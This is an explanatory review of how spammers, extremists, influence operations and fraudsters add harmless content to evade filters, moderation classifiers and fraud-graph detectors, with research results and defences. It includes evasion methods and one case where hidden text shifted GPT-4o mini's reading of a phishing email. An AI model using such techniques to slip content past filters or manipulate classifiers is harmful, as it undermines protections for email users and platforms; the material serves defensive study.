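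Talos also searched emails from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for a handful of CSS instructions that can hide content, and found them much more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate messages. Customers had reclassified all of these emails, so they were not a random sample. The search also counted content hidden for reasons unrelated to fooling filters. Marketing emails often contain invisible tracking images, and an email with a responsive design contains several layouts and hides all but the one that fits the reader's screen. The comparison shows that hiding instructions are a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much spam contains hidden harmless text.

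Hidden text may fool language models as well as filters that count words. Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the complete source of a phishing email about an expiring password. The model first classified the email's intent as "neutral", then as "positive" after Talos added a little hidden text. In a second example, hidden text changed the model's classification from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. Both examples use the same email, and Talos gives no success rate. They also test only intent and sentiment, which a filter might use as features, so they don't show that a complete filter would have let the email through. Larger experiments on language models better show how often such additions work.

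In July 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported that more than one million phishing attacks had used hidden text since April. The visible part promised expiring rewards, loyalty points or gift cards from retailers. The hidden part contained random stories, everyday conversation or notes that looked like they came from a work project. The senders hid the text in several ways at once, so that it stayed invisible if a mail program ignored one of them. Barracuda says generative AI lets senders produce endless ordinary-sounding paragraphs for free, so every email can carry a different story. That makes it harder to block a campaign by recognising its text, and probably makes retraining on particular words less effective.

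Barracuda itself detected the million attacks. The count shows that senders use the method on a large scale, but not how many of the emails would have passed other companies' filters, or how many would have been caught without the hidden text. Barracuda also sells protection against the attacks it describes. Senders may keep using the method even if it rarely works, because adding hidden text takes almost no effort.

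### Reading only what the recipient sees

The direct defense against hidden text is to remove it before the classifier processes the message. Talos recommends this and also recommends treating hidden text as a warning sign. A filter can use the HTML and CSS to determine which text is visible, or it can make an image of the email as the recipient would see it and extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR).

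Betts and colleagues used the second approach to find hidden content. They compared the set of words in the source with the set that OCR found in the image, using a measure called the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (words in both sets / words in either set)

If the source contains 100 different words and the recipient sees 60 of them, the distance is 0.4. The distance averaged 0.22 for emails with hidden content and 0.07 for emails without it. OCR mistakes can cause a mismatch even when nothing is hidden. A high distance therefore suggests hidden content, but a short hidden passage in a long email barely changes the distance.

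Hossary and Tomasin (2025), in *VBSF*, built a complete filter that works from an image of the email. One part classifies the words that OCR extracts, another classifies the email's appearance, and a final classifier combines the results. They also tested several text classifiers on about 7,800 emails. When they used the OCR text instead of the source text, accuracy rose from 94% to 96% for naive Bayes and from 80% to 96% for a support vector machine, and stayed at 96% for a third method. The complete system reached 98.3%. But Hossary and Tomasin had added tricks such as injected words to only a few of the emails, so these results are weak evidence of how well the system resists hidden text salting.

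Honest senders hide text too. SpamAssassin's *Bayes can be circumvented by faking invisible or near-invisible text* (2004), a discussion among its developers, reports a one-day test in which the rule for invisible text matched 10.7% of spam and 2.4% of legitimate mail. The rule would have a log-odds weight of ln(10.7 / 2.4) = +1.49 as a feature in a word-count classifier, slightly more than "claim" in the four-word example. If a mailbox received equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, 18% of the messages that matched would be legitimate. Hidden text should therefore add to a message's spam score, but it isn't enough to block the message by itself. Removing the hidden text avoids this problem, because an honest email still makes sense without it.

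However, removing invisible text also lets a sender hide the harmful part of a message if the filter mistakes it for invisible text. One participant in the SpamAssassin discussion produced a message that the filter classified as invisible but Firefox displayed normally, and argued that preventing this would require a nearly complete system for displaying HTML and CSS.

The developers also tested three ways of handling hidden words in the statistical part of the filter. The filter missed 270 spam messages when it ignored hidden words or counted them separately from visible ones, and 261 when it treated them like any other words. Each method wrongly blocked two legitimate messages. The difference is small, but it suggests that hidden text can sometimes help a filter. Spammers reused the same filler, so it became a sign of spam once the filter had learned it, and one developer suggested that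 this also helped the filter recognize spam with visible filler. The developer who ran the tests still preferred to count hidden words separately, arguing that attackers would exploit a filter that ignored them. SpamAssassin's code now includes a setting that does this, so "homework" has a different weight in hidden text than in visible text.

The same email can also look different to different recipients or at different times. Mail programs support different parts of CSS, and some emails contain instructions that only Microsoft's programs follow. Betts and colleagues excluded 1.26 million of the 3.3 million HTML spam emails in an archive because those emails loaded images from another server, where the sender can change a picture later or show it only to certain recipients. They later excluded another 135,000 that contained the Microsoft instructions. The version a filter checks on arrival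 may therefore differ from what the recipient sees an hour later.

The computing power that OCR needs is less of an obstacle than it was. In 2024, Betts and colleagues doubted that OCR was efficient enough to use on mail as it arrives. By September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described OCR as part of its email filter, which can take a picture of a message and analyse the text in it.

None of this helps against harmless text that the recipient can see. The sender can put a story below the offer in ordinary type, and a filter that reads only visible content will count every word. The SpamAssassin developers noticed in 2004 that much recent spam already left its filler visible. Checking for strings of unrelated words doesn't solve the problem either because, as Lowd and Meek point out, a sender can search the internet for real paragraphs that are rich in good words. Visible filler may reduce replies,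 but a recipient who has already read the offer has little reason to read the filler below it. Defending against visible filler requires a classifier that handles harmless evidence differently, for example by using multiple-instance learning to judge the parts of a message separately.

### Evidence from senders and links

A filter can also use evidence that added text doesn't change, such as the sender's history and where the links lead. Microsoft's report suggests how much this can help, although the campaign it describes disguised words. The senders offered business loans and credit, and put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter looking for that exact string would miss it. Microsoft's rule for detecting these characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Heavy use continued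 on weekdays for about three months.

Microsoft says its filter flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on detecting the invisible characters. These layers included reputation checks on the sender, IP address, links and domains, checks of the sender's identity, detection of brand impersonation, and machine-learning classifiers for spam and phishing. Microsoft doesn't report how much each layer contributed, so the figure doesn't show whether reputation and links would have been enough without the classifiers, some of which may have read the text.

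TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, a news report on the campaign, concludes that the evasion failed. That is a fair conclusion for Microsoft's filter, though other filters may have done worse. The invisible characters helped Microsoft detect the emails, because legitimate mail almost never contains them. The main exceptions were emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use these characters but which the detection rule could easily exclude. Text hidden with CSS is a weaker warning sign because many legitimate emails contain it.

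Senders can also take advantage of another organization's good reputation. The loan campaign went through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, which replaced the links in each message with links to its own tracking domains, so a filter checking the links would first find a well-known company. Most of the mail also came from internet addresses that the platform normally uses. In the retail campaign that Barracuda detected, the senders used hacked legitimate websites or lookalike domains, and set up DKIM, a digital signature that lets the receiving system check which domain signed a message, but not whether that domain is a lookalike.

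The effect of these signals also depends on how a filter combines them with the text. Lowd and Meek's filters used many features from message headers but added their scores to the same sum as the words' scores, so enough good words could outweigh a suspicious header. If a filter instead blocks any message with a known phishing link, adding a story cannot get that link through.

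## How well has it worked against platform moderation?

An email filter can use headers, links and the sender's history as well as words. A hate-speech classifier often uses only the text of a post, so added words can have a larger effect. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven such models from earlier research. The models are much older than those platforms use today, but the experiment shows how much the effect depends on the training data.

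### Seven hate-speech models

Two of the models used short character sequences as features and were trained on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as personal attacks or ordinary comments. The other five used words and were trained on tweets. These five were three neural networks of the same design (CNN+GRU), each trained on a different dataset, an LSTM, and a logistic regression that sorted tweets into three classes: hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither.

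Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 random words to every hateful text in the test data. They used either common English words or words from the harmless texts in the model's own training data, which a real attacker would have to know or guess. The tweets averaged about 20 words, so the added text was often longer than the message.

The table gives each model's F1 score on hateful texts. The "retrained" columns show the score under the same attack after adversarial training, in which the model also learned from correctly labelled texts with added words.

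| Model and training data | No added words | Common English words | Retrained | Words from harmless training texts | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
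| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| CNN+GRU, hateful tweets against offensive and ordinary ones | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Suppose the LSTM's precision and recall were both 0.70 before the attack, so that it caught 70 of every 100 hateful tweets. The attack changes only hateful tweets, so the number of false positives stays the same. An F1 score of 0.27 then means the model catches about 20 of the 100, and a score of 0.15 means it catches about 11.

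Adding words cut the character-based models' F1 scores by about a third. Of the six alterations that Gröndahl and colleagues tried, it hurt these models most. They had been more robust than the word-based models to most kinds of disguise, because a misspelled word still contains many familiar character sequences. Added words, however, bring harmless character sequences of their own. Knowing the training data helped the attacker little against these two models, but it nearly halved the LSTM's remaining score.

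A classifier's vulnerability depended on both its design and its training data. The LSTM and one of the CNN+GRU networks were trained on the same racist and sexist tweets, but the LSTM's performance fell far more. The same CNN+GRU design did much worse when trained on the dataset about refugees and Muslims, which contained only 414 hateful tweets. With so few hateful examples, many ordinary words can look harmless by chance.

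Added words barely changed the score of the three-class logistic regression. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which about three-quarters of the tweets were offensive but not hateful. A hateful tweet was therefore most likely to be mistaken for an offensive one, and common English words are rarely a sign that a tweet is offensive. The model's resistance came from this unusual set of labels, and it was not very accurate even before words were added. When a CNN+GRU network was trained on the same tweets with the offensive and ordinary ones merged into one class, added words reduced its score almost to zero.

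Adversarial training brought five of the six two-class models back to within 0.08 of their original scores. It worked less well for the two models trained on the dataset with the offensive tweets, where only about 6% of the tweets were hateful. The CNN+GRU network recovered to 0.38 and 0.27, short of its original 0.43. The three-class model did worse with adversarial training than without it, falling from 0.45 to 0.30 when the added words came from harmless training texts. Gröndahl and colleagues think the imbalance explains both results, because a model that sees the added words mostly in harmless tweets will keep treating them as harmless, but they did not check this by balancing the data. They also tested each model only on the kind of addition it had trained on, so the recoveries don't show how it would handle a new kind.

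### The "love" test and Perspective

The paper is named after its combined attack, which removes the spaces and adds the word "love". The attack reduced the F1 scores of the five word-based models to 0.01 or less, and those of the two character-based models from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

The friendly word probably contributed very little to this. In a separate test, removing the spaces alone reduced the F1 scores of the word-based models to 0.01 or less and those of the character-based models to 0.54 and 0.56. The comparison is rough because, according to the paper, F1 was averaged differently in the two tests. But it suggests that the "love" attack worked mainly because removing the spaces disguised the words, so the attack is poor evidence that one harmless word can hide a hateful message.

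The same caution applies to the test on Google's Perspective. Gröndahl and colleagues took nine insulting sentences, mostly about politics and climate change, that Perspective had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 for toxicity. After they removed the spaces and added "love", the scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.37, below the 0.40 upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of the nine scored either 0.35 or 0.37, even though the sentences differed in length and used different insults. Most likely, Perspective no longer recognized the insults and gave nearly the same score to any unrecognizable string followed by a friendly word. Gröndahl and colleagues did not report Perspective scores for added words alone.

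Perspective had already become better at handling some disguises. An earlier study had used typing errors, punctuation and extra spaces to lower the scores of the same nine sentences to between 0.02 and 0.20. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated those changes, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94.

Adding the swear word that made Perspective score "You are great" as toxic also raised the score of "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77 and that of "I am so tired" from 0.06 to 0.85. The word "love" did little to offset an adjacent swear word that Perspective could detect. Perspective defined toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that might drive people out of a discussion, so high scores for swearing were not clearly wrong by its own standard. They would be false positives for anyone using the tool to find hate speech.

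The research models made the same mistake. Gröndahl and colleagues gave five of the two-class models tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and four of them labelled 60% to 77% of these tweets as hateful. The fifth, the CNN+GRU network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims, labelled only 11% as hateful, because more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary and it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmlessness. This may also help explain why added words fooled it so easily, since many of them could have been missing from its vocabulary too.

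These false positives are a problem for the paper's suggestion that detectors look only for signs of hate. A detector that counted swear words as signs of hate would flag "I am so tired" with a swear word in it. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore also suggest trying detectors that ignore single swear words.

Jigsaw, the Google unit responsible for Perspective, will run the service only until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure about the measuring tools that research on language and language models depends on. After Perspective closes, outside researchers will be unable to repeat the 2018 tests on it or measure what added words do on their own.

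### Harmless images laid over a picture

An image overlay adds content but also disguises the picture by covering part of it, whereas text added after an insult leaves the insult unchanged. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) presents a test with 22 ways of altering a picture. Some lay icons, text or coloured patterns over the picture, or combine it with other photographs. The researchers, who worked at Google, had seen people use similar alterations to get past the company's image policy classifiers.

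The test pictures are ordinary photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dogs and birds. For each alteration, the researchers searched for settings that fooled a strong image classifier but left at least 48 of 50 sample pictures recognisable to a person. They also made sure that no image used as an overlay contained anything from the 16 categories, so a classifier that mislabels a dog after an overlay can't be responding to a second, equally valid subject.

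Models could train on 19 of the alterations, and the final test used the other three. One lays a coloured pattern over the picture, another uses a pattern of low-contrast triangles, and the last combines photographs and distorts the perspective. A model got credit for a picture only if it identified it under all three, because a real attacker can keep trying until one works.

Models trained on the 19 alterations became very accurate on those but improved much less on the three held back from training. A large network trained on all 19 did worse on those three than the biggest models of newer designs, which had not been trained on any altered pictures. Training on one overlay helped mainly with similar ones. For example, training on overlaid text clearly improved accuracy on coloured patterns, but training on combined photographs helped only slightly when the perspective was also distorted.

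Stimberg and colleagues also compared seven general methods of varying the training pictures. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, helped most, perhaps because it trains the network on pictures overlaid on one another. Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes, the standard defence in research on image classifiers, reduced accuracy on the altered pictures.

These results are only indirect evidence about moderation. A model that must choose among 16 categories can choose any of 15 wrong answers, but a harmful image gets through moderation only if the classifier labels it harmless. Stimberg and colleagues also don't say how often the alterations they saw at Google succeeded. More recent tests on commercial services mostly concern disguising harmful content rather than adding harmless content to it. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Bissyandé and Klein (2026) got unsafe images past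 three image-moderation services with simple changes such as inverting the colours.

### Misleading cues in false news

A false news story may contain no harmful words, so a classifier that looks for misinformation may rely on tone or style instead. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this reliance by having a small Llama 3 model rewrite true and false items from 16 datasets so that each carried a chosen cue. The cue could be positive or negative sentiment, formal or informal tone, simple or complex words, or the supposed age or gender of the writer.

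They then reversed the pairing of cues and labels between training and testing. For example, false items might be negative and true items positive in the training data, and the other way round in the test data. A detector that has learned "negative means false" will get the test items wrong. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for four of the seven detectors.

| Cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral | Llama 3 |
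|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 80.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 6.4 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Writer's age | 73.4 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| Writer's gender | 74.3 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Classifiers trained on the labelled items used text features from BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same family. With the first three cues, these classifiers did far worse than chance, because they had learned the cue so thoroughly that they got almost everything wrong when it was reversed. A detector trained on items with planted sentiment worked reasonably well as a sentiment classifier, although it hadn't been trained as one. Three other detectors, which were designed to resist such biases, scored only 7% to 17% with the same three cues.

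The writer's age and gender had little effect, probably because the rewriting model failed to convey them. Three expert annotators identified the intended age or gender barely more often than chance would predict, but their answers agreed closely with the intended sentiment, tone and word choice.

The language models Mistral and Llama 3 judged the items from a prompt without training on the labels, so they could not learn the planted pairing. Their accuracy hardly changed, but it was already low, since 54% is barely better than guessing if true and false items are equally common. Tests on newer systems are needed to show whether stronger language models can be both this stable and accurate enough to be useful.

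Wan and colleagues controlled the training data as well as the test data, which someone posting false news normally can't do, so the fall from 78% to 9% is not the success rate of an attack. When they tested the rewritten items in the usual way, without reversing the pairing, accuracy changed only slightly. Rewriting a false story in a cheerful tone therefore helps it evade a detector only if the detector has already learned to associate cheerfulness with truth. The method also rewords the story itself instead of adding a harmless paragraph to it.

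Existing data can supply some of the necessary skew. In another test, Wan and colleagues left the texts unchanged but selected training and test items so that the link between sentiment and truth was reversed from one set to the other. On Pheme, a dataset of rumours, the accuracy of the DeBERTa classifier fell from 89.7% with randomly chosen training items to 31.0%. On AntiVax, another dataset, it fell only from 96.1% to 90.2%. In a few datasets, reversing a cue improved accuracy. A poster who doesn't know what data the detector learned from would have trouble guessing which tone to use.

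Their remedy, SMF, uses a language model to paraphrase items, summarise their factual content and neutralise their sentiment. This makes detectors less able to learn from tone or wording, and a factual summary might also drop irrelevant additions. Wan and colleagues report that SMF consistently improved five detectors across the 16 datasets when they planted cues. They did not test it on harmless paragraphs added to unchanged false stories, though it is reasonable to guess that it would help there.

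### Extremist videos with innocent openings

Investigators have found people using harmless additions on real platforms, but it's much harder to tell whether they work. The clearest descriptions come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors extremism. In *The Propaganda Pipeline*, Ayad (2020) followed a network of Islamic State supporters on Facebook for 87 days. One of their videos opened with 36 seconds of Quran recitation and footage from a mainstream documentary before cutting to a 52-minute Islamic State film. Other videos carried the branding of news organisations such as the BBC and France 24. Fifty items from the network stayed up for a month and drew more than 34,000 views.

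The harmless openings may have had little to do with this. The supporters also disguised the videos by covering the Islamic State logo. Ayad thinks the edits mainly got past Facebook's hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known terrorist videos. An edit can prevent a match without exploiting any learned association between innocent footage and harmless posts. Other accounts connected to the network posted official Islamic State videos without hiding anything, and one posted five full-length videos in a week. The edits also didn't always work. The user who posted the 52-minute film said they were sharing it again because an earlier copy had been deleted, and Facebook's normal procedures removed 250 of the 288 accounts in the study.

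One case comes closer to a good word attack. A user posted an Islamic State video containing several beheadings with the description "the terrorist Daesh", a hostile name that the group's supporters would not normally use. The video was still online more than two weeks later, with over 16,300 views. Ayad believes the description probably protected it. A classifier could have learned that posts with such wording usually report on or condemn the group. But this is a single video, and nobody posted a copy with a neutral description for comparison.

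Islamic State supporters were still using innocent openings years later. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026) describes an Islamic State video on Instagram that showed a still image for its first three seconds and had more than 111,000 views. The study also found unaltered Islamic State videos on Facebook with tens of thousands of views each. Engagement with terrorist content was higher than the institute's analysts had previously recorded, but Ayad could not tell whether the cause was weaker moderation, how the platforms work, or the supporters' tactics.

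Other reports show how varied the additions are. *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State*, published in 2025, lists Netflix and CNN branding among current disguises. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes supporters who put Islamic State audio over unrelated videos or place one video inside another. Neither source gives a success rate.

### Adverts and pages with ordinary material

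Outside researchers mostly find material that is still online, so they overlook many failed attempts. Platforms' own reports have the opposite bias because they describe operations the platform has caught and leave out successful ones that remain hidden.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes several influence operations that used harmless material. One, which Meta traced to France and Spain, attracted followers with patriotic adverts that had no political message, then showed them political content in ordinary posts. Meta says the aim was to avoid its rules on political advertising. The operation spent about $21,400 on adverts, and its Facebook Pages had about 184,200 followers. An operation from Russia created Pages months in advance, posted legitimate news on them, and then renamed them all shortly before a campaign about the Hungarian election. A third operation used language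 models to write ordinary articles for its websites and placed influence content among them.

In these cases, the harmless material was mostly in separate posts. It could make an account or website look more trustworthy, but it would not lower the score of a political post that a classifier judged by itself. The follower numbers show that operators can build an audience this way, but not that a classifier passed the later posts because of the earlier ones.

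Meta says it identified the influence networks in the report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, and that it removes such networks for deception and coordination, whatever they post. Adding ordinary articles does not hide accounts that post identical messages within moments of each other, as some in the third operation did. To avoid this kind of detection, an operator also has to make the accounts' activity and connections look ordinary.

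## How do fraudsters use ordinary activity as camouflage?

Sellers of fake reviews or followers use many accounts they control to review products or follow profiles for paying customers. Each fake review may read like a real one, but together the reviews form a pattern of connections. A review site can record this pattern as a graph, with accounts and products as points, or nodes, and each review as a link between them. On a social network the links are follows, and in a payment system they can be purchases that connect cards to shops. Sellers use the same accounts for many customers, so the graph contains a dense block of links between those accounts and the products or profiles they promote. Camouflage is ordinary-looking activity that sellers add to hide this block.

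*FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists four kinds of camouflage. Fraudulent accounts can review honest products at random, or they can favour popular products, as ordinary shoppers do. A fraudster can also hijack honest people's accounts, which already have a real history. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) reports that hijacked accounts are common in the market for Twitter followers. Finally, a fraudster can trick honest users into reviewing the promoted products, which makes both the products and the fraudulent accounts look more ordinary.

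Suppose 100 fraudulent accounts each review the same ten products and nothing else. Each account then adds 90 reviews of other, popular products. Only 10% of its reviews are now of the original ten, and on its own it looks like a keen shopper with varied tastes. But the 100 accounts and ten products are still connected by the original 1,000 reviews, one for every possible pairing of account and product.

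### How FRAUDAR finds the group

The detector that Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) present in *FRAUDAR* scores groups instead of single accounts:

score = total weight of the links inside the group / number of accounts and products in the group

A link to a product with *d* reviews weighs 1/ln(*d* + 5). In the example, each of the ten products has 100 reviews, so each link weighs 1/ln(105) = 0.215 and the group scores 1,000 × 0.215 / 110 = 1.95. A link to a product with 10,000 reviews weighs only 0.109. Without this adjustment, the densest part of the graph would often be a set of very popular products or celebrities. Hooi and colleagues add that a product whose 100 reviews all come from one group is more suspicious than one with 1,000 reviews, 100 of them from the group.

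The 9,000 camouflage reviews leave the group's score at 1.95 because they go to products outside the group. They change neither the links inside the group nor the number of reviews its ten products have. This holds only because the weight depends on the product. If the weight depended on how many reviews the account had written, the extra reviews would lower the group's score from 3.36 to 1.95.

To search for the highest-scoring group, FRAUDAR starts with every account and product in the graph. It repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes the least link weight and updates the contributions of its neighbours, until nothing is left. It then returns the highest-scoring set from any stage. An account with two reviews, both of products with 10,000 reviews, contributes 0.22, so FRAUDAR removes it early. Each fraudulent account in the example contributes at least 2.15 as long as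 the ten products remain.

This procedure can miss the best group, but the set it returns always scores at least half as much as the best one. Every member of the best group must contribute at least the group's score, because removing a member that contributed less would raise the average. When FRAUDAR first removes a member of the best group, that member is the smallest contributor left, so everything else in the set contributes at least as much. Adding up the contributions counts each link twice, once at each end, so the set's score at that moment is at least half the best score.

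The result limits how much fraud can go undetected in a graph. Suppose the best set FRAUDAR finds scores 0.5, so that no group can score above 1. Suppose also that a group has 100 accounts and ten products, and at least half of each product's reviews are fake. Each product then has at most 200 reviews, and the group can have at most 110 × ln(205) ≈ 586 internal links. Using the same method, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 fraudulent accounts promoting 100 to 1,000 products on TripAdvisor could make less than 2% of the possible links without becoming detectable.

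However, FRAUDAR may return an honest group instead of the fraudulent one, because some honest groups are also dense. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unlikely to catch a fraud group much less dense than those honest groups. The proof also covers only links that the fraudulent accounts add. If the fraudster tricks 100 honest people into reviewing each of the ten products, the weight of each link falls from 0.215 to 0.188, which lowers the group's score.

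Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by planting 200 fraudulent accounts and 200 fraudulent products in a sample of Amazon reviews. When at least 4% of the possible links between these accounts and products were present, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95, whether the accounts used no camouflage, random links, links to popular products or hijacked accounts. An older method, SpokEn, reached 0.9 only without camouflage and at densities above 6%. FRAUDAR did about as well when honest users also reviewed the fraudulent products at half the density. But in the tests with random links and links to popular products, each account added about one camouflage link per fraudulent link, compared with nine in the example above.

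They also ran FRAUDAR on 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, with 68% of all possible links between the two groups. The researchers checked a sample of accounts by hand, without knowing which were in the block. They labelled 57% of the block's followers and 40% of its followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar follower counts and 12% of randomly chosen accounts. Many accounts in the block had advertised follower-buying services. This is good evidence that the block was largely fraudulent, although an account can be deleted for innocent reasons and nobody knows how many fraud groups FRAUDAR missed.

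### Spreading the links over more accounts

A fraudster can also lower the score without camouflage by spreading the same number of reviews over more accounts. If 200 accounts each review five of the ten products, the group still has 1,000 links, but its score falls from 1.95 to 1.02. Ban and colleagues cite a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used 3 million accounts to follow 20 profiles. A different subset of the accounts followed each profile.

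FraudTrap, their detector, compares the products with one another:

similarity = accounts that reviewed both products / accounts that reviewed either product

In the original group, every product has the same 100 reviewers, so any two have a similarity of 1. If the 200 accounts choose their five products at random, two products still share about 44 of their 156 reviewers, a similarity of 0.29. Unrelated products usually share almost no reviewers. Ban and colleagues give a similar example with 100 accounts and 50 products, where doubling the number of accounts cut the density of the original graph from 0.134 to 0.049, but every pair of products still had reviewers in common.

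Camouflage reviews don't change who reviewed the fraudulent products, so the similarities between those products stay the same. The extra reviews create only tiny similarities with popular products. If all 100 accounts review a product with 10,000 reviews, its similarity to a fraudulent product is at most 0.01. FraudTrap groups products using only the three strongest similarities a product has with each group, so many weak similarities can't add up and pull a fraudulent product into an honest group. It then ranks the groups by size, the average similarity of their products and the average number of reviewers two products share.

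Ban and colleagues measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent item above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they planted five fraud groups in Amazon office-product reviews, four of them with camouflage, FraudTrap had an AUC of 0.999 for fraudulent products and FRAUDAR 0.892. The difference was much smaller on three Yelp datasets, where the task was to detect restaurants with more than 40 reviews labeled fake. The methods tied at 0.991 on one dataset, and FraudTrap led by 0.861 to 0.853 and 0.779 to 0.747 on the others. FraudTrap was designed to find the pattern that the planted groups follow, so the Yelp results are probably a better guide to its advantage in practice.

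A fraudster with enough accounts could evade both methods. If 1,000 accounts each review one of the ten products, no two products share a fraudulent reviewer. But this takes ten times as many accounts as the original scheme, and Ban and colleagues argue that fraudsters have to reuse accounts to make a profit.

### Networks that average over neighbours

Unlike FRAUDAR, which needs no labelled examples, a graph neural network (GNN) learns from labels. It can use an account's features, such as how often it posts, as well as its links. It repeatedly combines each node's features with a summary of its neighbours' features, often an average. This helps if fraudsters are mostly connected to other fraudsters, but it also lets camouflage dilute the evidence, much as neutral words dilute a scam in a model that averages over a text.

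Suppose fraudulent accounts start with a suspicion score of 0.9 and honest ones with 0.1. A graph neural network (GNN) then updates each account's score, giving equal weight to the account's own score and the average of its neighbours' scores. A fraudulent account with only fraudulent neighbours stays at 0.9. If nine of its ten neighbours are honest, their average is 0.18 and the account's score falls to 0.54. A real GNN combines many learned features instead of one score, but the averaging works the same way.

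Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, looked for this pattern among Yelp reviews and Amazon reviewers. They linked Yelp reviews that had the same author, or that covered the same product and either gave the same star rating or were posted in the same month. Reviews by the same author had the same label, fake or genuine, in 90% of cases. For the other two types of link, they report only 5%. On Amazon, the figure was 19% for reviewers of the same product, and 3% to 4% for reviewers linked by similar text or by giving the same star rating within a week.

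Much of this mixing would happen without any deliberate camouflage, although Dou and colleagues interpret the low figures as camouflage that worked. Genuine reviews outnumber fake ones by about six to one in the Yelp data, and a fake five-star review is automatically linked to every genuine five-star review of the same restaurant. The labels are also imperfect, since the Yelp ones came from the site's own filter, and on Amazon the researchers counted people as fraudulent if less than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". Whether or not anyone planned it, the figures do show that a network averaging over all these links would mix fraudsters with many honest neighbours.

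CARE-GNN counters this camouflage by filtering each node's neighbours before averaging them. A small classifier estimates from each node's own features how likely the node is to be fraudulent. The network then keeps only the neighbours whose estimates are closest to the node's own. During training, the program adjusts the share of neighbours it keeps for each type of link, raising it when the chosen neighbours become more similar to the node and lowering it when they become less similar.

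With 40% of the data for training, CARE-GNN had an AUC of 0.757 on Yelp, compared with 0.525 for a standard GNN and 0.621 for the best competing method. On Amazon the figures were 0.897, 0.743 and 0.855. On Amazon, the small classifier alone did about as well as the full network, so the links added little information beyond the features. The filter also depends on those features, so a fraudster who imitates honest accounts well enough can make honest neighbours pass it.

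### Gangs that add new accounts

The tests of CARE-GNN used fraud that was already in the data, so they didn't show what happens when fraudsters respond to the detector. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) simulated gangs that add new nodes, which could be accounts, reviews or insurance claims, around their existing fraudulent ones. The new nodes change what surrounds the existing nodes but not their features or the links they already had.

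The attack program, MonTi, chooses the features and links of all the new nodes together. It has access to the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so it trains against a standard GNN instead. For news articles and Yelp reviews, the number of new nodes was about 5% of the total number of gang members and their direct neighbours, with an upper limit for large gangs. For insurance claims, it was about 20%. Choi and colleagues also limited the number of new links.

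The table shows the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed. PC-GNN and GAGA are two other GNNs designed for fraud detection.

| Data | CARE-GNN, before → after | PC-GNN, before → after | GAGA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| Fake Yelp reviews | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| Fraudulent insurance claims | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

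The attack roughly doubled CARE-GNN's misses on news and reviews but had little effect on insurance claims, even with the larger allowance. GAGA, which collects information from groups of neighbours, was less affected than CARE-GNN on news and reviews but more affected on insurance claims. Some of the detectors missed about half of the fraud even before the attack.

Much of the effect didn't depend on choosing links or features carefully. CARE-GNN still missed 79.6% of the fake news articles when Choi and colleagues chose the links at random, and 78.2% when they instead copied the new nodes' features from random existing nodes. A gang without a program like MonTi might therefore still benefit from adding ordinary-looking accounts, although nobody tested random links and copied features together.

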